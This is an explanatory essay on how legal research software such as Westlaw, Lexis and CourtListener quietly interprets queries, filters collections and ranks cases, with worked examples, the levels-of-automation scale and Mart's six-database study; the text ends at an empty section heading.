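# Hidden software decisions in legal research and the user's loss of control

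## What control over a legal search consists of

Legal research means finding the statutes, court decisions and other sources that govern a legal question. Lawyers once used printed reports and indexes, but now do nearly all of it with search software such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The user types a query and receives a list of documents or, in products released since about 2023, a written answer with citations. To produce that result, the software chooses how to interpret the query, which collections to search and which documents to rank highest. Many of these are hidden decisions, which the software makes without telling the user that it made them, or how.

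Similar choices are built into web search engines and medical databases. Legal research is a useful case to study because lawyers have a professional duty to research competently, and because an older search method, still in use, leaves many of these choices to the user and so allows a comparison.

### What a lawyer is looking for

A lawyer preparing a case looks above all for binding authority, meaning a statute or a higher court's decision that the judge has to follow. A decision from another state may persuade the judge but does not bind her. The lawyer also needs adverse authority, the sources that go against the client. The other side will probably find them, and Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids a lawyer from knowingly withholding from the court directly adverse authority in the controlling jurisdiction that the opponent has not cited.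 Finally, the lawyer must check that each case is still good law, because a later court may have overruled it or a legislature may have rewritten the statute it applied. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that shows how later cases have treated an earlier one.

One legal authority can outweigh many others. Suppose the lawyer for a trucking company finds fifteen trial-court decisions holding that a driver has no duty to inspect a sealed load. A contrary decision by the state's supreme court outweighs all fifteen. If her brief omits it, her client may lose the motion and she may lose some credibility with the judge.

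The chance that a search will miss that decision depends on retrieval, which selects documents from a collection in response to a query, and on ranking, which orders them by estimated relevance. If a database of 10,000 cases contains 20 that bear on the trucking question, a search might return 25 cases, 15 of them relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents in the collection that the search found, in this case 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant, in this case 15 out of 25, or 60 percent. A looser search might return 100 cases, including 19 of the 20 relevant ones, which would raise recall to 95 percent and cut precision to 19 percent.

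Ranking matters because few people read to the end of a list. If the lawyer stops after the first ten results of the original search, and eight of those are relevant, the precision of what she has read is 80 percent but the recall is only 40 percent. The list looks good to her. She can judge precision by reading, but she cannot calculate recall without knowing how many relevant cases she has not seen. Even if she knew that the full search had a recall of 75 percent, she would not know whether the supreme court decision is one of the five missing cases.

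### Two ways to search

In a terms-and-connectors (Boolean) search, the user states exactly which words must appear and how they must be combined. In a natural-language search, the user writes ordinary words, which the software interprets before it looks for documents. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, compared the two in a 2016 article for the American Bar Association's *ABA Journal*, *Does machine-learning-powered software make good research decisions?*, using the example of a lawyer who wants to know what duties truck drivers have.

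The terms-and-connectors version is dut! /s "truck driver". The exclamation mark stands for any ending, so "dut!" matches "duty" and "duties", and "/s" requires the word to appear in the same sentence as the phrase "truck driver". The search retrieves every case in the selected database that meets this condition and no others. Applied literally, it would also retrieve a case with a sentence about a Dutch truck driver, but a user who saw that case in her results could tell at once why it was there and rewrite the query.

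The natural-language version is "duties of truck drivers". Sheppard explains that the software might add "responsibility" or "commercial motor vehicle operator" to this query. It might also favor cases that use "truck driver" often over cases that use "duty" often, which could raise the ranking of a case about an injured driver that contains little about duties. The product's designers make these choices before anyone types a query. Sheppard concludes that these searches can make important decisions "automatically and without the searcher's knowledge".

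Sheppard accepts that these decisions can improve a search. If the supreme court in the trucking example wrote "commercial motor vehicle operator" throughout its opinion, the terms-and-connectors search would miss the case, but the natural-language search might well find it. A lawyer can therefore gain control over a search while getting worse results, or the reverse.

His article describes how such products work but does not test them. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017), a study by the director of the University of Colorado's law library, supports his description. Mart lists choices that only a product's programming team knows, including which words the software reduces to their roots and which legal phrases it recognizes without quotation marks. She also ran the same searches in six legal databases, and only about seven percent of the cases appeared in all six. The engineers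 of each product had evidently made different choices, and a lawyer with access to one product cannot easily tell which choices shaped her results.

### The parts of control

Control over a search consists of knowing that the software is making a decision, being able to see what it decided, and being able to change that decision. A user can lose any one of these and keep the other two, as three imaginary versions of the truck-driver search show.

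Suppose legal research software adds related words to every query. A settings page lists the added words and has a switch to turn the feature off, but the search screen does not show that the feature exists. A lawyer who has never opened the settings page could see and change this decision, but she does not know there is anything to look for.

A similar loss of control has occurred in aviation. In 2013 the landing gear and tail of Asiana flight 214 struck the seawall at San Francisco airport. According to the accident report quoted in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), the autothrottle went into a mode in which it did not control airspeed after a series of inputs by the pilot, and neither the two pilots nor the observer with them noticed the change. The crew could still have set the thrust by hand. Workload and fatigue also contributed to the accident, according to the report, but the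 unnoticed mode change left experienced people relying on the autothrottle to control airspeed when it no longer did.

A second version of the search software displays the notice "related terms included" next to a switch but does not list the terms. The lawyer knows about the decision to add terms and can reverse it, but she cannot see which terms the software added. Mart found researchers in a similar position because they cannot see the list of synonyms that a database may add. The switch is crude because it removes all the added terms together, including "commercial motor vehicle operator", which the lawyer would have wanted, and "responsibility", which she might not.

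The last version shows the full expanded query above the results but doesn't let the user edit it. If "responsibility" brings in several hundred cases about insurers, the lawyer can see why but can't fix it within that search. She is still better off than a user who doesn't know the query was expanded, because she can allow for the extra cases as she reads or switch to a terms-and-connectors search.

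The first of the three losses is probably the most serious in practice, because a person who does not know of a decision has no reason to ask about it or try to change it. It also distinguishes unknowing delegation from knowing delegation. A law firm partner who asks a junior colleague to find the cases on truck drivers' duties knows that the colleague will choose the search terms, and she can ask which ones. A lawyer who types "duties of truck drivers", believing the software will search for only those words, delegates that choice unknowingly as soon as the software adds another word.

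Many lawyers are somewhere between these two. Mart tells researchers to remember that an algorithm, a set of step-by-step instructions, produces every list of results they see, and most lawyers would presumably say they already know this. But in one of Mart's examples, a user enters five search terms and the software, depending on how its designers set it, may return documents that contain only four. A lawyer can know that software ranks her results without knowing that it has treated one of her terms as optional, and only the more specific knowledge would give her a reason to run the search again. The same search may therefore involve both knowing and unknowing delegation, so each decision has to be considered separately.

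### The levels-of-automation scale

Engineers studied how to divide choices between people and computers long before legal databases offered natural-language search. The best-known scheme comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. No robot could then do such work entirely on its own, so the report describes the arrangements between full manual operation and full autonomy.

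Their original table ran to three pages, according to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). It broke an activity into functions (requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it) and showed which functions the person and the computer each performed at each level. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a simplified version with one line per level, which most later writers use. The table below paraphrases the simplified version and applies each level to one decision from Sheppard's example, whether to add "commercial motor vehicle operator" to the query.

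| Level | What the computer does | The same level in a legal search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything | The user thinks of the phrase and types it |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists every related term in a thesaurus |
| 3 | Reduces the alternatives to a few | The screen lists the four likeliest terms |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen proposes the phrase |
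| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The software adds the phrase after a click on "accept" |
| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts | The software adds the phrase unless the user objects within ten seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The software adds the phrase and displays it above the results |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The software adds the phrase and shows it on a page that the user has to open |
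| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software adds the phrase and displays a notice only when its own rules call for one |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The software adds the phrase and shows this nowhere |

From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for anyone. The search could be identical at all four of these levels, with the same phrase added and the same cases on the list, and only what the user learns about it would differ. At level 7 the user delegates knowingly, provided that they read the notice. At level 8 the user has to ask, and so must first suspect that there is something to ask about. At level 9 the absence of a notice may mean that the software changed nothing or that its rules did not call for a message. Sheridan left out level 9 when he restated the scale in 2014 with nine steps, and went straight from informing on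 request to ignoring the human.

The 2000 revision also distinguished four stages of work that can be automated: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This distinction is useful for legal research because some stages can be much more automated than others. Software may gather and sort the cases almost unaided, while the lawyer alone decides which to cite.

Where each kind of search belongs on the scale depends on the decision, as Sheridan and Verplank intended when they confined their table, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step". A terms-and-connectors search belongs at level 1 for the choice of which words a document must contain. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels as those at which a person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision, which fits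 a lawyer who writes dut! /s "truck driver" and presses enter. For the same choice, a natural-language search of the kind Sheppard described belongs at level 10, or at 8 if the product has a page that shows the expanded query. Both kinds of search are at level 10 for the order of the results if the product sorts them by its own formula and never displays it.

These are high levels compared with other software. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) examined programs in which a person and a computer explore data together using charts, and found only five of the ten levels in use. At the highest of these, the system acts on its own and then informs the user. The comparison is loose because the makers of these programs had set out to share the work with the user, but it suggests that unannounced action is a design choice rather than a requirement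 of automation.

The scale's upper levels sort systems by what they disclose but omit the third part of control, whether the user can undo the result. Johnson and colleagues note a similar omission at level 6, where the human has time to stop the computer but the 1978 table includes no stop function. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the scale's overall design. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a single line from manual to automatic wrongly implies that more automation must mean less human control, and he proposes measuring the two separately. A search tool that automatically added a dozen related terms, listed them and let the user remove any of them would score high on both automation and human control.

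Johnson and colleagues also question whether the levels are in the right order. The scale treats a computer that narrows the options as a low form of automation. But whoever gets the options may hold the power if they can also filter them and the person choosing has no other way to learn what they were. A ranked list of cases fits this description closely. The lawyer in the trucking example may choose freely among the ten decisions on her screen, but she cannot choose the supreme court's decision if the software has left it out.

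## How software changes the query and limits what is searched

The software can leave out a case before it ranks anything. After the user clicks "search", it determines what kind of search to run, which of the typed words to use, which words to add and which part of the collection to search.

### Choosing the kind of search

Westlaw and Lexis, the main research service of LexisNexis, each have a single search box for natural-language and terms-and-connectors queries, and the software classifies a query by its form. Suppose a lawyer types "fraudulent & contract" to require both words. On Lexis, a connector such as "and" is enough to start a terms-and-connectors search, according to Melissa Abernathy's University of San Diego teaching slides, *Advanced Search* (2025). Westlaw runs the same query as a natural-language search. *How to search with Boolean Terms and Connectors* (2020), from Westlaw's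 owner Thomson Reuters, uses this query to illustrate the rule. The Westlaw results may therefore include cases that lack one of the two words, and a lawyer who thinks she has excluded such cases will misread the list.

A user can force a terms-and-connectors search on Westlaw by adding a connector such as "/s" or by using the Advanced Search page. The rule for what triggers this kind of search may also change between versions. In the 2020 guide, a phrase in quotation marks is enough, but according to Abernathy it now works only if the user has changed a setting. She also warns that a terms-and-connectors query with a mistake may run as a natural-language search. Lexis displays the type of search on the results page, so the user can notice the switch there.

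### Changing the words

In a natural-language search, the software usually drops common words first. LexisNexis gives "the", "any" and "it" as examples. If a lawyer types "exclusion for acts of any insured", the software searches, in effect, for "exclusion", "acts" and "insured". The search no longer distinguishes insurance policies that exclude the acts of "any insured" from those that exclude the acts of "the insured". That difference can decide whether an innocent spouse recovers after the other spouse burns down the house. Some software lets users edit the list of dropped words, as Relativity's *Making the dtSearch noise word list searchable* explains for Relativity, a program for reviewing documents in litigation.

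Stemming reduces words to their roots, so a search for one form of a word also finds others. A Lexis search for "investigates" also finds "investigated" and "investigation", according to LexisNexis' *How Do I Search for Variations of Words?*. This usually helps, but it does not work for every word. "Ox" finds "oxen" and "woman" finds "women", but "money" does not find "monies", a plural still used in contracts and trust deeds. A user who has seen stemming work on other words has no reason to expect this gap.

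LexisNexis applies stemming to terms-and-connectors searches as well, so even a Boolean search on Lexis is not entirely literal. Quotation marks turn stemming off there, so "amend" in quotation marks does not find "amendment". On Westlaw, Abernathy points out, "damage" in quotation marks still retrieves "damages". The user has to put a pound sign before the word instead. A lawyer who moves from Lexis to Westlaw and keeps using quotation marks therefore loses control over stemming without seeing an error message.

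The software may also add synonyms, as in the truck-driver example. CourtListener, a free case-law site run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, uses a list of nearly 1,000 synonyms in its keyword search, according to Free Law Project's *The Citegeist Relevancy Engine*. William Yao, writing for the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, reports that Westlaw's algorithm runs more than sixty queries, which look for alternate terms, frequently cited documents, and analytical sources on the issue.

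Other tools leave the choice to the user. In Westlaw's terms-and-connectors mode, the user ticks the synonyms she wants in a list, according to Thomson Reuters' *Use the thesaurus*. OnLAW, a California legal research service, has a synonym switch that is off by default, according to CEB's *OnLAW® User Guide*. The same function can therefore be near the bottom of the levels-of-automation scale in one product or mode and near the top in another.

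Software that recognizes legal phrases can widen or narrow a search. When a user types "summary judgment" (a ruling without a trial) into a natural-language search, LexisNexis searches for the phrase and for each word separately, so the results can include documents that contain only "summary". In a terms-and-connectors search, LexisNexis says it treats "search and seizure" as one phrase and ignores the "and" as a connector. A user who wanted both words anywhere in the document would miss cases that discuss the search in one paragraph and the seizure in another. Even a blank space between words means "and" in Bloomberg Law and "or" in Westlaw, while its meaning in Lexis depends on the rest of the query, according to Drake Law Library's *Bloomberg Law, Lexis, and Westlaw Search Techniques*.

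Finally, the software has to decide what to do with a document that lacks one of the typed words. Lexis has two settings for natural-language searches. "Expanded" results may include documents that lack some of the terms, while "Standard" results are a shorter list that an algorithm selects for relevance. LexisNexis' *Search Types*, a help page for the Canadian version, describes the standard results as "only the top" and the expanded results as all of them. A user who doesn't know about the setting may mistake the short list for everything the search found. However, since at least 2021, Lexis+ has marked missing words below each result and offered a "must include" option, as LexisNexis' *Knowledge & Research Consultant Research Tip* (2021) explains.

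### An invented example

In an invented example, a tenant's dog has bitten a visitor, and the visitor's lawyer wants to know whether the landlord is liable. The lawyer types "landlord dog bite" into a database that contains six cases, four of them relevant.

The first run requires all three words exactly as typed. The second accepts "lessor" or "owner" in place of "landlord". The third uses the original words again but makes "bite" optional.

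| Case | Relevant? | Literal | Synonyms added | "Bite" optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A landlord who knew that a tenant's dog might bite owed a duty to visitors. | Yes | Found | Found | Found |
| 2. A lessor was liable for a bite by a tenant's dog that he knew to be dangerous. | Yes | – | Found | – |
| 3. A landlord was liable after a tenant's dog, known to be vicious, mauled a child. | Yes | – | – | Found |
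| 4. A landlord could evict a tenant whose dog barked all night. | No | – | – | Found |
| 5. The owner of a house was liable for a bite by his own dog. | No | – | Found | – |
| 6. A lessor was liable for injuries caused by a tenant's pit bull. | Yes | – | – | – |

The literal search finds only case 1. Adding synonyms brings in cases 2 and 5. The third run returns cases 1, 3 and 4. The second and third runs each return three cases, two of them relevant, so they have the same precision (67 percent) and recall (50 percent). But a lawyer who saw only one of these two lists would miss a relevant case that the other contains, and she could not tell from the length or quality of her list which rule the software had applied.

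Using both rules at once would find the first five cases and raise recall to 75 percent, but two of those five would be irrelevant. Case 6 would still be missing because its text contains neither "dog" nor a listed synonym. If the state's highest court decided case 6, missing it would matter more than all the improvements.

### Search by meaning

Semantic search could find case 6 because it compares meanings and does not depend on shared words. Free Law Project (2026) added it to CourtListener's website in May 2026, six months after offering it to programmers. A machine-learning model converts each court opinion, and the user's query, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. CourtListener's vectors have 768 numbers each, according to Free Law Project's *Semantic Search* (2025). Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, even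 if one text contains "pit bull" and the other "dog".

The software measures closeness by cosine similarity. For a query vector **q** and a document vector **d**, the formula is:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ × ‖**d**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

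Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with the query at (3, 4) and a case at (4, 3). The products of the matching numbers add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and each vector has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A second case at (4, −3) has a similarity of (12 − 12)/25, or 0.

This calculation scores every document but doesn't separate matches from non-matches, so the software needs a cutoff. A common one is to keep the k highest-scoring texts, where the designers choose k. The texts may be whole opinions or, in many systems, passages from them. Tools that write answers also use these passages as the material for the answer.

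Suppose k is 10, and the tenth case scores 0.81 while the eleventh scores 0.80. The software drops the eleventh, although it may be just as relevant and the model's scores are hardly precise enough to separate the two. If 20 cases in the collection are relevant, recall cannot exceed 10/20, or 50 percent, however good the model is. If the software ranks passages instead of whole cases, the search can miss even more relevant cases, because three or four of the ten places may go to passages from the same opinion.

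The user sees no sign of any of this. A terms-and-connectors search that finds 300 cases displays a count of 300, so she at least knows she has a lot to read. A top-10 search returns ten results whether the collection holds three relevant cases or 300, so she can't tell from the length of the list how many relevant cases there are. Her results can also change even if her query stays the same. If a new case is added to the database and scores higher than the tenth result, that result drops off the list.

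Free Law Project uses an approximate nearest-neighbor algorithm, which avoids comparing the query with every stored vector. Such algorithms are much faster on a large collection but can miss some documents that a full comparison would have put in the top k.

Search by meaning can also ignore a word the user considers essential. If a lawyer needs cases under a particular statute, an opinion about a similar statute may have a vector just as close to her query. Free Law Project (2025) acknowledges that users may be annoyed when its semantic search returns opinions without a word they require. It therefore offers a hybrid search, in which the user combines keyword phrases with ordinary language.

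### Default filters and gaps in the collection

Software can't find a document, however well it matches the query, if it isn't searching the collection that contains it. Westlaw's jurisdiction setting is "All Federal" unless the user changes it, according to *Main Search Box*, a Stanislaus State library guide, though other accounts may have a different default. State law governs the dog-bite question, so if the lawyer types "landlord dog bite" with the setting at "All Federal", she misses the decisions of the state's own courts. She may not notice, because federal courts sometimes decide questions of state law and her list of results probably won't be empty.

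A default the lawyer chose herself can have the same effect. vLex, another research company, lets users of its assistant Vincent save default jurisdictions and change them for a single query, as its *Managing Your Default Jurisdictions* explains. A lawyer who chose California last year may have forgotten that choice when she takes on a Nevada case today. Date settings carry a similar risk. For her comparison of six databases, Mart had to instruct her research assistants to check that Fastcase's start date was set to "before 1925".

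Finally, each database's collection limits what a search can find. As of 2017, according to Mart, Westlaw and Lexis Advance (an earlier version of Lexis) covered published federal trial court decisions back to the eighteenth century, while Google Scholar's coverage began in 1923, Casetext's in 1925, Fastcase's in 1932 and Ravel's in 1933. The gap hardly affected her study, because only two of the roughly 3,000 results she reviewed were older than 1933, but it would affect a lawyer relying on a decision from 1910. Google Scholar also left out unreported cases, which courts do not select for publication. Mart attributes exclusions of treatises and articles to copyright, licensing and editorial concerns.

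A user can look up a collection's start date, but she is less likely to think to do so when a search for an old case returns a full page of newer ones.

### Filtering before or after the search

Search results can also depend on when the user applies a filter. Mart gives an example in a footnote to her 2017 article. The query, "agency follows clear congressional intent", was meant to find reported cases from one federal trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan.

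On Westlaw, her assistants were instructed to select the federal trial courts in Michigan, run the search, and then narrow the results to the Eastern District and to reported cases. This produced 2,920 cases. Entering the same query in the main search box and applying all the filters afterwards produced 4. Lexis Advance returned 338 cases either way. Three of the other databases were also consistent, with 652 cases in Google Scholar, 216 in Ravel and 68 in Fastcase.

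Mart does not explain the Westlaw figures. One plausible explanation is a cut-off like the one described above. If a search of the whole country kept only a limited number of top-scoring cases, and only four of those came from the Eastern District, then filtering for that district afterwards would leave only four, because a filter cannot restore cases that the search did not keep.

A smaller example from the same generation of the product fits this explanation. *Terms and Connectors Searching on WestlawNext v. Westlaw*, a post on the C|M|Law Library Blog, describes a search for "sexual battery" and "excited utterance" on WestlawNext (as Westlaw was then called) that returned 52 cases. Filtering those results for both phrases left 20, although 30 cases in the database contained both. The original search had evidently missed the other ten.

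Each example rests on a single query, so neither shows how often this happened. Both also describe old versions of the software. The *ABA Journal* published a short account of Mart's research in 2018, *Results may vary in legal research databases*, and later added a note that every provider had changed its algorithms since she collected her data in 2015. The gap between 2,920 and 4 is therefore not evidence about Westlaw today, but it does show that two ways of searching that a reasonable user would consider equivalent could produce very different results. LexisNexis seems to have recognized the problem, because a company representative told Mart that it had adjusted its algorithms to return the same number of results in either order.

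### What the vendors disclose now

The help pages of LexisNexis explain many aspects of how its software processes a query, including which kinds of words it ignores and how it treats phrases. The company has also added explanations to the results page. A chart called the Search Tree shows how many results each term brought in (LexisNexis, 2021), and a later feature shows how the software ran a query and lets the user run it the other way (LexisNexis, 2023).

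Thomson Reuters provides less detail about searching in Westlaw Advantage than in Westlaw Edge, an earlier version. The Westlaw Edge page *Search with Terms and Connectors* warns that a user who searches for "liable" without also searching for "liability" may miss relevant documents. The Westlaw Advantage page of the same title has only a few general sentences about connectors. Thomson Reuters' training page *How to search using Boolean Terms and Connectors* states that the product "recognizes both formats" of query but does not give the rule for telling them apart.

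None of these LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters pages lists the synonyms the software adds or gives the number of documents a natural-language search keeps. Yao writes that legal database providers tend to treat their algorithms as trade secrets, which would explain why they describe a search's features more readily than its settings.

Free Law Project has published the model that turns opinions and queries into vectors, along with the software that runs it (Gao, 2025). A researcher with some programming skill who knows of a case that CourtListener failed to return could therefore calculate the case's similarity to her query and check whether the model caused the omission. On Westlaw, she could only change the query and try again.

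## How software ranks cases and marks them as good law

After selecting a set of cases, the software ranks them and marks some with a symbol warning that a later court has overruled or criticized them. A lawyer in a hurry may read only the first few cases and skip any with a red symbol, so the rules for ranking and marking cases affect which law she finds and uses.

### How a ranking formula works

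Ranking software gives each case a score and sorts the cases by it. The simplest kind of formula is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is a feature of the case, such as how often later cases have cited it, converted here to a scale from 0 to 1. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. Commercial formulas may be more complicated, but their designers also have to decide how much each feature should count.

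Vendors disclose some of the features they use to rank cases. According to Mart, Lexis Advance considered how close together the search terms were, whether all of them appeared, and how prominent and recent the opinion was. Casetext used the frequency of the search terms, the number of citations, the date and the jurisdiction. A study of Google Scholar that she cites concluded that citation counts had the most weight, while how often a search term appeared in the text seemed to make no difference. Two Westlaw researchers wrote that their ranking could use dozens of weighted features. Fastcase let users see and adjust its weights.

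In the invented example below, three cases match the query "duties of truck drivers". Adams is a much-cited decision on drivers' duties in general, and Clark is a recent ruling about a sealed load. The last two rows give two possible sets of weights, one favoring authority and the other favoring similarity to the query.

| | Text match | Citations | Recency | Court | Past use | Score, authority weights | Score, similarity weights |
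|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (state supreme court, 1985) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Baker (appeals court, 2009) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Clark (trial court, 2024) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| *Authority weights* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| *Similarity weights* | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |

With the authority weights, Adams scores (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 1.0) + (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.72, and the order is Adams, Baker, Clark. The similarity weights reverse the order to Clark, Baker, Adams. Neither order is wrong, because a lawyer who needs the controlling rule should see Adams first, while a lawyer who already knows Adams and wants a case with similar facts should see Clark first. Both lawyers type the same query, and the designers have already chosen the weights.

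The lawyer would probably read every case on a list of only three, but on a list of 300, a similar change in the weights could move a case from the first page to a page she never opens.

### Learning from clicks

Past use, the last feature in the table, comes from records of what earlier users did. If many people who ran a similar search opened a case, the software can treat that as a sign that the case is useful and rank it higher.

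People tend to click on whatever is at the top. In a 2013 study of Google traffic that Mart cites, the first result drew 33 percent of the traffic and the first ten together drew 92 percent, so results two through ten averaged less than 7 percent each.

Suppose a search returns two invented cases, Davis with a text score of 0.80 and Evans with 0.79, a difference too small to mean anything. Users click on the first result 30 percent of the time and on the second 10 percent of the time, whatever the cases contain. After 1,000 searches, Davis has 300 clicks and Evans has 100. The software then adds a bonus of 0.2 multiplied by each case's share of those 400 clicks:

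- Davis: 0.80 + (0.2 × 0.75) = 0.95
- Evans: 0.79 + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.84

The gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.11, although nobody has learned anything about the two cases. Another 1,000 searches would produce the same split of clicks and leave Davis in front. If the engineers then improved their measure of text match and Evans's match score rose to 0.85, its total would be 0.90 and it would still trail Davis. Had Evans started in first place, it would have received the 300 clicks and would now lead by 0.94 to 0.85.

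Real users read titles and summaries before they click, so their choices contain some information about quality. Engineers can also correct for position by comparing a case's clicks with the number expected for any case in that position. Davis received 300 of an expected 300 and Evans 100 of an expected 100, so after this correction their bonuses would be equal. The correction depends on a good estimate of how much position affects clicks, and it works poorly for cases so far down the list that almost nobody sees them.

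### The dispute over WestlawNext

Lawyers and librarians argued about this kind of feedback after Thomson Reuters released WestlawNext in 2010. The software recorded which documents users viewed, printed, saved or put in folders, and used those records to rank later results. The law librarian Ronald Wheeler, in *Does WestlawNext Really Change Everything* (2011), called for more research into the new system. He accepted that using these records would usually produce a useful result, but warned that it could obscure "the less popular result, the most esoteric tidbit of legal information" (quoted in Yasmin Sokkar Harker, *Invisible Hands and the Triple (Quadruple?) Helix Dilemma*, 2021). Wheeler thought that people who write about changing the law would suffer most, because they often need material that few others have opened.

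Mike Dahn, a senior vice president at Thomson Reuters, replied in an interview summarized in Legal Current's *WestlawNext*. He objected to the word "crowdsourcing" because the company did not ask customers to work on the algorithm. He also said that usage patterns were only one feature of the ranking, not its core. He added that WestlawNext had richer usage data than most search engines and that search engineers had more than a decade of experience dealing with popularity effects.

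Both men could be right. In the Davis and Evans example, text match counts for five times as much as clicks, so usage is a minor part of the formula, yet it determines which case comes first. A minor feature can settle the order whenever the major ones are nearly tied. But if Thomson Reuters corrected well for position, the effect on unusual cases could be small. The company could test this by running the same searches with the usage weight set to zero and checking which relevant cases moved up. Outside researchers cannot run that test because they cannot turn the feature off.

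### Mart's comparison of six databases

Outsiders can still compare the lists that different products return. Mart's study began with a single search she ran for a conference presentation in 2013. She entered "right to receive information", a small but well-defined concept in constitutional law, in Lexis Advance, Fastcase, WestlawNext and Google Scholar, and looked at the first ten results from each. By her count, 28 of the 40 cases appeared on only one list, and she judged 16 of those 28 relevant.

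Mart repeated the search in 2016. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a different order, and WestlawNext replaced three. Lexis Advance replaced seven, all with cases that had already been in its database in 2013. Fastcase replaced all ten, and only two of the new cases postdated the first search. New decisions therefore explain little of the change, and engineers had presumably altered the software. Fastcase's list improved only slightly, from one relevant result in 2013 to two in 2016 by Mart's standards. But both relevant cases in 2016 were new to the list, and a lawyer who had relied on the 2013 list would have had no obvious reason to repeat the search.

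One search proves little, so Mart expanded the study to 50 searches in six databases: Casetext, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Lexis Advance, Ravel and Westlaw. She limited each search to the reported cases of one jurisdiction, so all six products searched nearly identical sets of documents. One query, "criminal sentence enhancement findings by jury required", covered the federal Sixth Circuit. Five law students read the first ten results of each search in each database, 3,000 in all. The data are from 2015. The students had a description of the legal issue behind each query and marked a case as relevant if they would definitely or probably save it for further review.

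On average, 40 percent of a database's top ten cases appeared in no other database's top ten. Another 25 percent appeared in two databases, 15 percent in three and 9.5 percent in four. Westlaw and Lexis Advance, the two oldest services, shared only 28 percent of their top ten cases for the same search, or about three in ten, according to Mart's article in the *ABA Journal*.

Mart's figures for the cases that all six databases returned are inconsistent. The introduction to her 2017 article and the opening of her *ABA Journal* article both put the share at about 7 percent. Later, the *ABA Journal* article gives 7 percent as the share found in "five or six" databases. The results section of the 2017 article gives slightly less than 7 percent for "five databases and in six databases", which could mean each group or both together. The shares for all the groups add up to about 96.5 percent on one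 reading and 103.5 percent on the other, so the totals do not show which reading is correct. On either reading, no more than about 7 percent of the cases appeared in all six databases.

The databases also differed in how many of their results were relevant. The last column of the table is calculated from Mart's figures for the top ten and the top five.

| Database | Relevant, top ten | Relevant, top five | Relevant, places six to ten |
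|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67.0% | 77.6% | 56% |
| Lexis Advance | 57.0% | 64.4% | 50% |
| Fastcase | 44.7% | 49.2% | 40% |
| Google Scholar | 44.6% | 46.0% | 43% |
| Ravel | 40.5% | 43.8% | 37% |
| Casetext | 39.7% | 45.0% | 34% |

On all six services, a higher share of the first five results were relevant than of the next five, though the difference was small on Google Scholar. On Westlaw, more than half of results six to ten were still relevant, so a user who stopped after five would have missed useful cases.

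Many of the cases that only one database returned were relevant. About 33 percent of Westlaw's top ten results were both relevant and absent from the other five lists, according to the *ABA Journal* article. The figure was almost 20 percent for Lexis Advance and averaged 12 percent for the other four.

### What Mart's study cannot show

Databases can return different results without one being worse than another. If a collection contains 40 relevant cases, two databases could each return ten of them with no cases in common. Both lists would have a precision of 100 percent, and a lawyer who read both would double her recall from 25 to 50 percent. The low overlap shows that the choice of database affects what a lawyer sees, but not that any of the databases failed.

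The relevance figures are a better guide to quality, but they measure only precision. The students did not look for relevant cases below the tenth place, so nobody knows how many each search missed. They also did not rate how important each case was. Mart points out that a list with two relevant cases may be better than a list with eight if those two are the leading decisions on the subject. Judging importance would have required an expert in each area of law.

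The students' judgments were also subjective. Mart had all five students review the same five queries and calculated their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The result was 0.50, which she describes as moderate. At that level of agreement, small differences between databases are meaningless, such as the tenth of a point between Fastcase and Google Scholar. The gap of more than 20 points between Westlaw and the four newer services is harder to attribute to subjective judgment.

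However, the design of the searches may have affected that gap. Each query contained a legal phrase without quotation marks, which Mart acknowledges may have favored products that recognized such phrases automatically. A practicing lawyer would also revise a disappointing query, and a second search might bring up cases that the first had ranked low.

The age of the data is now the most serious limitation, because all six providers have changed their algorithms since 2015. Nobody appears to have published a replication. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (2023) still relied on Mart's results when it discussed why databases differ. In a different kind of comparison, described in LawSites' *Study Says Casetext Beats LexisNexis Research, LexisNexis Calls Foul* (2018), researchers timed themselves on assigned tasks and rated the relevance of what they found. Those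 using Casetext could upload documents from the lawsuit to guide the search. Casetext compiled the results itself, and LexisNexis disputed them.

### Old categories in new software

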